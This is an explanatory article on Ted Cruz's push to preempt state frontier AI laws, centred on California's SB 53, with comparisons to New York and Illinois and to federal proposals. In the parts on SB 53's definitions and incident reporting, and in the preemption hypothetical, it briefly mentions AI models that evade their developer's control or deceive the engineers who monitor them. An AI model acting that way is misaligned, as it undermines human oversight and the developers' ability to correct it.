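# Ted Cruz's criticism of California's frontier AI laws, including SB 53

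## What SB 53 requires and how federal law can override state law

Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, chairs the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Since 2025 he has argued that federal law should override state rules on artificial intelligence (AI), and has used California's legislation as his main example. The most prominent California law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

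Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53. The state Senate gave it final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a note by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation.

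### Which companies and which risks

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model, without training a frontier model of its own, has no duties under the act.

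Most of those duties turn on the term *catastrophic risk*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also follow one of three patterns:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
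- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Summaries often shorten the first figure to 50 deaths, but serious injuries also count. The synopsis in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, leaves them out. The definition does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. It also excludes risks from a model repeating information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

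### What developers must do

SB 53's central requirement is that a large frontier developer publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model), and the risks of using a model inside the company before any release. The developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, but it must comply with its framework and can be fined for a breach. It could lawfully weaken its commitments, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

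Developers must publish a *transparency report* by the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller frontier developer's report gives the release date, supported languages, intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A "system card" or "model card", the technical document that AI companies already tend to publish with a model, satisfies the requirement if it contains the same information. Developers may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from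 internal use of their models, by default every three months.

Serious incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Any frontier developer, large or small, has 15 days from discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

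- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- unauthorized access to model weights, or theft of or tampering with them, that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

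Every category on this list except deception requires actual harm. If a thief copied a company's most capable model, for example, the company would not have to report it under the weights category until somebody was hurt. Legislators narrowed the list during 2025, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counts the change among amendments that responded to the bill's opponents. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary with company names removed.

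SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish or silence such an employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee who sues shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Legislators removed contractors, including outside testers, from these protections before the bill passed.

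Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version set the maximum at $10 million. A large frontier developer by definition has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that doesn't publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

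SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. It does not require developers to get a license or let officials block a model before release. It creates no new liability to people harmed by a model, but they keep any remedies they have under other laws. It has no rules on bias, privacy, or what a model may say. Its ban on false statements applies to what companies themselves say about their catastrophic risks or their compliance with their own frameworks, and it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

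### Where SB 53 gives way, and where it takes over

Several clauses of SB 53 anticipate federal action, and the most detailed concerns incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as having met the state duty, even if the federal standard doesn't require reports to California. A developer that makes this choice and then fails to meet the federal standard has violated SB 53. No similar clause applies to the framework or the transparency reports.

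SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, or to the extent that federal law preempts it. The preemption clause adds little, since the Constitution would produce the same result without it. SB 53 itself overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California's legislature thus chose one statewide rule over many local ones, which is the same kind of choice that Cruz wants Congress to make for the country.

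### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 53 replaced a much more demanding proposal, also by Wiener. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have applied to models above the same 10^26 threshold that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty harms, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. The bill required annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, and identity checks on large customers of computing clusters. It also created a state Board of Frontier Models and set penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's training compute cost, or 30 percent for repeat violations. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the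 largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might prove as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The new law dropped the shutdown requirement, the release ban, the audits, the board and the duties on computing clusters. It kept a threshold based on computing power, so it only partly addresses Newsom's objection.

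### How Congress can displace a state law

*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose. Courts may infer it when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs a federal goal, or when federal regulation of a field is so thorough that it leaves states no room, as with nuclear safety. An executive order is a weaker basis for preemption. President Trump's December 2025 order promotes legal challenges to state AI laws, but Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal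 Push* (2026) judged the effort's success far from certain. Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations, not state laws.

Congress could affect a law like SB 53 by banning such state laws outright, attaching a condition to federal money, or setting a federal standard that serves as either a ceiling, which states can't exceed, or a floor, which they can. These options differ greatly in practice. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers its model has been deceiving the engineers who monitor it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services.

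An *outright ban* stops states from regulating a subject without replacing their rules with a federal one. The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025, and the Senate removed, was such a ban. Under an outright ban, California could not enforce the 15-day deadline, and the developer could keep the discovery to itself unless another law applied. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that Congress has usually supplied a federal rule when it overrode state ones. The nearest thing to an exception in their history may be the 1978 airline law, which cut back federal regulation and barred states from regulating fares and routes, but federal aviation rules still governed the industry.

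Whether Congress could constitutionally ban state AI laws without creating a federal standard is disputed. Fu and Phillips-Robins read Supreme Court precedent to mean that Congress may close a field to the states only if it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. The concern is the anticommandeering doctrine, which bars Congress from giving orders directly to state governments. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that a moratorium without a federal standard would be a bad idea but within Congress's power. The disagreement is over whether a law that only frees companies from state rules regulates those companies or commands the states. Congress has not enacted such a ban for AI, so no court has had to decide.

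A *condition attached to federal money* leaves the state law in force but withholds funding from a state that keeps it. Cruz proposed one in June 2025 as a substitute for the House's ban. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reported that states that regulated AI would lose federal funding for broadband projects. The program was worth $42.45 billion nationally, and LawAI, a legal research group, warned that the Commerce Department could put a state's whole share at risk. The developer in the example would still have 15 days to report, but California's legislators would have to decide whether keeping that duty was worth losing the money.

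A *federal ceiling* sets a national standard and forbids states to go beyond it. Such statutes often prohibit state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In a 2012 case about California's slaughterhouse rules, the Supreme Court held that this wording displaced the state's extra requirements even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets, as the Congressional Research Service explains. If Congress gave AI developers 30 days to report an incident and made that a ceiling, federal law would displace California's 15-day deadline for the same reason. A 30-day state deadline could survive, because the Court has let states keep requirements that match the federal ones. Congress can also write exceptions into a ceiling. When it overrode state vehicle emission rules in 1967, it let California alone seek a waiver to keep stricter ones.

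A *federal floor* sets a minimum and lets states add stricter rules. The Clean Water Act, for example, displaces state pollution standards that are weaker than the federal standard and allows those that are more protective, according to ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization. With a 30-day federal floor, the developer would still owe California a report within 15 days. If the federal deadline were 72 hours, the developer would have to meet it, and California's office could choose to accept the federal rule under SB 53's equivalence clause. The 30-day rule probably would not qualify, since it is looser than California's.

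The reach of any preemption clause matters as much as its type. SB 53 is severable, so if one part is held invalid, the rest stays in force. A federal ceiling on incident reporting alone would leave the frameworks and the whistleblower protections untouched. One that covered all state rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models would remove nearly everything. Careful drafting does not fully settle a federal law's reach, because the Supreme Court has held that a statute with an express preemption clause can also implicitly preempt state law that the clause does not mention.

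## The moratorium, the SANDBOX Act and Cruz's later federal proposals

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. Cruz took charge of the provision in the Senate. The moratorium was his first and broadest attempt to override state AI laws. His later proposals differ considerably in what they would have done to SB 53.

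### The moratorium

The House version would have banned all state regulation of AI, according to The Texas Tribune. SB 53 was still a bill in California's legislature at the time. If the ban had become law, California could have passed SB 53 but not enforced it, because the bill regulates only AI models and their developers.

A plain ban was unlikely to survive in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and Republicans held 53 seats. A budget bill can pass with a simple majority, but under the Senate's Byrd Rule each provision must relate directly to the budget. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, under which a state could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it refrained from regulating AI for ten years.

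Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk, a concern LawAI shared. Cruz's staff replied in a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, that the program was optional and that participating states could keep "tech-neutral" laws, meaning those that don't single out AI, on subjects such as privacy and child safety. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the provision complied with the Byrd Rule, and Cruz declared the issue "settled". That ruling concerned budget procedure and did not determine how much money a state could lose.

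Under Cruz's version, California could have kept SB 53 by giving up the money. The exemption for tech-neutral laws would not have covered SB 53, which applies only to AI. Losing a share of $500 million divided among the states would have been a small loss for California, but a threat to its broadband funding would have put real pressure on legislators who had not yet voted on the final bill.

Business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers backed Cruz, as did the Club for Growth, a conservative group that said California and Colorado "shouldn't regulate AI to death". Opposition came from both parties, and the Texas Tribune counted four Republican senators among the firmest opponents: Rand Paul, Ron Johnson, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

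Some of the resistance came from Cruz's own state. Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law that would probably have made Texas ineligible for the new fund. State senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, called the provision "federal overreach". Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who wrote the Texas law, said in Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* that he took his objections to Cruz's staff.

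Cruz tried to save the moratorium through a deal with Blackburn that would have cut it from ten years to five. He told the Senate that the deal protected children and the rights of creative artists. Its exemptions for children and artists would not have covered a law on catastrophic risk, so California would still have had to choose between SB 53 and the money for those five years. Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June, saying its wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". Cruz said it "would have passed easily" and blamed "outside interests" for its collapse. Blackburn then approached Cantwell, and the two sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

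On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for the amendment removing the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against the amendment. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea of a moratorium was. By the night before, at least four Republicans had come out against the provision, enough to defeat it if Democrats voted together, so its supporters had little reason to vote to keep it. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who favored a moratorium, told Privacy Daily that the final text was "simply not workable".

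### The five-pillar framework

On 10 September 2025, three days before California's Senate gave SB 53 final approval, Cruz released a framework for federal AI legislation. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) describes its five "pillars":

- promoting innovation, including faster permits for infrastructure and access to federal data for training models
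- protecting free speech, including from foreign censorship
- preventing a "patchwork" of burdensome state and foreign AI rules
- stopping harmful uses of AI, such as impersonation scams and sexual depictions of children
- defending human dignity, including by opposing AI-driven eugenics

The third pillar is the one that bears on SB 53. Under it, Cruz proposed to clarify federal standards in a way that would probably preempt state laws, but he didn't say what those standards would require, and so what would replace a law like California's. At a hearing that day, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Congress should return to preemption. He told Cruz that his office wanted to work "very closely" with him on it, according to Claims Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025).

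### How the SANDBOX Act would work

Cruz introduced one bill, the SANDBOX Act, with the framework. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under relaxed rules for a limited time. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* traces American sandboxes to a 2016 British program for financial technology and notes that Utah opened one to all industries in 2021.

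Cruz's bill would create a federal version for AI, run by Kratsios's office. Suppose a company is developing a driverless truck, and a federal regulation assumes that every truck has a human driver. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, mentions transportation rules of this kind among those that companies might want to escape. The details below come from that article and from Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*:

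1. The company asks the White House office to waive or modify the regulation. It must describe foreseeable risks, including risks to health and safety, economic damage and unfair or deceptive practices, and show that the benefits outweigh them.
2. The agency responsible for the regulation has 90 days to decide, or to seek more time. If it does neither, the White House office may presume that the agency does not object.
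3. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to the White House office, which has the final say.
4. A successful company gets a waiver for up to two years. It must report incidents in which its product causes harm.
5. The company can ask for up to four renewals of two years each, so a waiver could last ten years in all.

The White House office could also set up a faster procedure for particular regulations. The agencies that enforce those regulations would have to consent, but if they refused, the office could appeal and decide the appeal itself. Each year the office would send Congress a list of regulations to repeal or amend based on the program's results. Congress could act on the list by simple majority in both chambers, without a Senate filibuster, so a temporary waiver for one company could lead to the rule's repeal for everyone.

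The consumer group Public Citizen said the bill "treats Americans as test subjects". The group particularly objected to the White House office's power to overrule agencies that refuse a waiver. J.B. Branch, who works on technology policy for the group, denied that regulation was holding AI companies back, citing their record valuations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, supported the bill.

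Cruz answered that a sandbox is "not a free pass" and that AI companies would still have to "follow the same laws as everyone else". His prepared remarks, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, add that a waiver would come with a written agreement making the company responsible for mitigating risks to health and consumers. Cruz is right about much of the law. Kraus explains that the program could not waive federal statutes or take away consumers' right to sue, and that criminal liability would remain for any offense a waiver did not expressly cover. But the purpose of a waiver is to exempt a company from a regulation, so the company with the driverless truck would be free of a rule that its competitors still had to obey. Cruz's answer also does not address Public Citizen's complaint about who decides. A White House office with a mission to promote AI could grant the waiver even if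 an agency with expertise in truck safety found the risk too high.

The SANDBOX Act would not have affected SB 53. Kraus notes that the bill cannot rescind state laws, and a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal points out that it contains no ban on state regulation. A frontier developer with a federal waiver would still have to publish its safety framework in California and report incidents there. The bill also provides for cooperation with states that run similar programs, including joint applications for relief from federal and state rules. Cruz's case against state AI laws appeared in the framework he released with the bill, not in the bill itself.

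### The executive order of December 2025

Cruz said that the moratorium was not dead, and before the end of 2025 its supporters tried again, but failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws, and Cruz joined him at the signing.

The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed, from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. The funding restriction resembles the condition on federal funds that Cruz failed to get through the Senate that summer.

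SB 53 still took effect three weeks later. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order could remove SB 53 only if a court found that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides it, or if California's legislators decided that the money mattered more. Kratsios had told Cruz's committee in September that there were limits to what the executive branch could do, and Cruz had agreed that Congress needed to legislate.

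Cruz's committee was slow to act on AI legislation. It had scheduled an AI *markup* before the August 2026 recess. At a markup, members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. Cruz canceled the meeting, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Talks on catastrophic risk

By September 2026 Cruz was negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risk with Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune and Klobuchar had worked on a similar bill in the previous Congress. Public concern about AI was rising quickly that month, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development and a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*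 (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go.

The senators had published no text, so the known terms come from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the negotiators were discussing a *duty of care*, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was meeting the duty and send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would apply only to the most advanced models.

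These terms are much stricter than SB 53's and closer to those of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Cruz had not publicly endorsed the leaked terms, so they do not show that he had come to favor regulation of that kind. His office did not immediately answer Reuters's questions. On X, he described the talks more narrowly, as concerning catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

Another reported term would block states from enforcing their own laws on "certain risks" from AI models. It is far narrower than the moratorium, which would have covered state AI regulation in general, but it concerns the same subject as SB 53. Its effect would depend on which risks Congress listed. If Congress listed only biological and nuclear threats, California could probably still enforce SB 53 as it applies to autonomous cyberattacks and to models that escape human control. If the list covered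 catastrophic risk as a whole, California could enforce little of SB 53. Developers would then have federal duties instead of California's, whereas the moratorium would have left them with neither.

The negotiators faced several obstacles. Trump said existing law already gave the government the powers it needed, and called concern about AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Cantwell was not part of the talks, though she had given the negotiators her views. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that she opposed a light-touch approach, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that she also published her own framework on catastrophic AI risks. Cruz said in mid-September that his committee was "working hard" toward a markup, but that the markup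 depended on bipartisan agreement.

On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on that agreement were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the November elections, so any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the elections and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said.

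### Cruz's objection to Warner's bill

Later that day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Cruz objected, which stopped the bill that day but didn't show how many senators would have voted for it.

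Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with power to set binding technical standards for developers. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. SB 53's ordinary deadline is 15 days, so California's law would have remained stricter on that point unless Congress preempted it.

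Cruz told the Senate that he shared the concern about AI safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar, but he objected to the bill for three main reasons. He thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges", which fits the part that federal courts would reportedly play in his own negotiations. He also said that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", and that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

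The last reason links these talks most closely to his earlier campaign. In 2025 Cruz tried to stop state regulation without offering a federal rule on catastrophic risk. A year later he was willing to negotiate such a rule, but he still wanted any federal law to deal with the states' laws as well. In the remarks Roll Call reported, he did not mention SB 53 by name or say whether states should be free to go further than Congress.

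Warner promised to keep pressing for his bill, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). On 30 September, Cruz also blocked a bill by Blackburn, his former partner in the moratorium deal, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

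Other members of Congress have since moved away from Cruz on preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress on 4 December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The change is clearest in the FRONTIER Act. The original, written by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's new version would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

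## Cruz's argument against California's AI laws, claim by claim

Cruz made most of his remarks about California in the autumn of 2025, as SB 53 was becoming law. On 16 September, at Politico's AI and Tech Summit in Washington, he asked whether people wanted "Karen Bass and comrade Mamdani" setting the rules for AI. Bass is the mayor of Los Angeles, and Zohran Mamdani was then running for mayor of New York. Council (2025) reported in *Control over tech* that Cruz did not cite a specific California law or proposal. He asked much the same question at an Axios event that week, also naming Newsom, according to a transcript in PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*.

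Cruz said that California's new technology laws were motivating him to try again to override state AI rules (Punchbowl News, *Cruz says California AI laws should spur preemption*). In late October he told Politico that California was "essentially mandating that AI be 'woke'".

Cruz doesn't name SB 53 in any of these remarks, which concern California's AI laws in general. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes more than a dozen new ones. Cruz also criticized a specific bill that Newsom had vetoed, evidently SB 1047. He said it would have had "a crippling effect on American AI" and was "so left wing" that even Newsom wouldn't sign it, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. But in his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest models, not to its politics.

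Cruz makes four claims: that state AI laws contradict one another, that California's rules become the whole country's rules, that those rules are left-wing, and that they could cause the United States to lose its race with China.

### Contradictory state laws

At the Politico summit, Cruz called for "one clear federal standard" and said that contradictory rules from every state and city would ensure failure, MeriTalk reported. Strictly speaking, two laws contradict each other only if a company can't obey both. The best test of whether SB 53 contradicts other states' laws is to compare it with those that New York and Illinois have since enacted for the same companies and risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and replaced it with an amended version in March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026.

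All three laws use the 10^26 training threshold, the $500 million revenue test and nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describe the main differences below.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
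| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules specific to frontier AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement filed with the state | No | At least every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

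(One comparison, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, gives Illinois's ordinary deadline as 15 days, but Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) agrees with Davis Wright Tremaine on 72 hours.)

None of these differences forces a company to break one law to obey another. A developer that discovers a reportable incident on Monday morning can meet every ordinary deadline by reporting to all three states by Thursday morning. The audit that Illinois requires doesn't violate California or New York law. Cooley concludes that a single compliance program for California and New York is feasible if developers plan for the differences.

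Developers do face duplication, because they will report to three agencies and pay fees in New York and Illinois. New York's regulator also has broad power to write further rules, so the laws could diverge. All three states let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois accepts one only if it also requires audits as rigorous as its own. If the federal government adopted a reporting standard without audits, a developer might be able to use it in California and New York but not in Illinois.

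Cruz's claim was stronger when he made it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and defined the harms differently from California. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, warned in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that companies might face "a medley of compliance burdens". Even then, a company could have obeyed both states by following the stricter rule. New York's 2026 amendments settled most of the differences between the two states without Congress. They removed the release ban and replaced much of New York's text with California's, as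 MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains.

Cruz's warning about mayors doesn't apply to SB 53 either. The law overrides new local rules on the subject, so Bass could not write her own. Illinois also lets only the state regulate the subject. New York's law doesn't mention local rules, so Cruz's worry about Mamdani is somewhat more plausible.

Supporters of preemption often point to the number of state bills. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, with data only through July. Texas had enacted 12, more than any other state, and California 3, though California passed most of its AI laws later in the year. These totals are weak evidence that state laws conflict. According to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed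 National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, most of the legislation concerns AI funding and economic development, product safety, and institutions for governing AI. A grant program in one state doesn't conflict with a safety rule in another. CCIA predicts that new laws will conflict but doesn't name a pair that does.

The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on how businesses *use* AI, such as in hiring or lending, because those laws can affect companies of every size. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* raises this concern for start-ups. A start-up that SB 53 doesn't cover may well have to follow several states' rules on automated decisions.

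Cruz described himself as "a ferocious believer in federalism", but said that the Constitution gives Congress the job of setting rules for interstate commerce. AI companies do sell the same models everywhere, which is a reason to want one national rule even if state laws don't conflict, but it doesn't determine how strict that rule should be.

### California as the national rule-maker

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said at the same Politico summit that he didn't want California "to set the rules for AI across the country". The evidence largely supports Cruz and Krishnan on this point. Andrew Lokay, an analyst at Beacon Policy Advisors, predicted in *We have no peers* that companies might simplify compliance by applying California's rules everywhere. SB 53 makes this especially likely because a safety framework on a company's website can be read in any state, and a company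 has little reason to run separate safety procedures for the same model.

New York and Illinois then adopted California's template. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a "de facto national compliance standard", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls it "essentially a national framework". These are lawyers' forecasts, because the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 2027. But the template has also reached Congress. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, tracked the state laws closely and took its 15-day and 24-hour reporting deadlines from SB 53.

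Some of this originated outside California. CSIS, a Washington think tank, traces the computing threshold in most of the state bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and notes that the same companies and experts advised several governments at once.

The second claim is hard to reconcile with the first. If companies follow California's rules throughout the country, they are not struggling with 50 contradictory sets of rules. Both claims can hold only if companies follow the strictest state's rule on each point. A developer would then follow California's template, New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's audit requirement, a combination that no single legislature chose. Each new state could add a requirement that in practice applies nationwide.

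This argument is about who should decide, and it holds even if SB 53 is a reasonable law. The American Mind's *We Shouldn't Let Blue States Dictate Our AI Policy* makes it openly. It concedes that SB 53 is "much tamer than it could have been" but argues that one state should not have so much influence over national security. Texans can't vote for California's legislators, and the same kind of complaint would be fair about any state law with national effects, including one from Texas.

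One response is for Congress to adopt SB 53's approach itself. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, has treated the law as a possible national standard. His position is hard to reconcile with the idea that SB 53 is extreme, since he served in the same administration that was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Opposition to using it as a federal standard came from people who want more regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

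### "Woke" AI

Cruz's October remark to Politico does not describe SB 53, which has no rules on bias or on what a model may say. The bill's nearest language concerns CalCompute, a proposed public cloud platform. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of the bill, describes the platform's purpose as expanding "safe and equitable AI research". This provision sets up a group to design the platform and puts no condition on anyone's model.

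Support for such laws has also crossed party lines. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists broadly bipartisan sponsorship for the Illinois law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, examines all three states' laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

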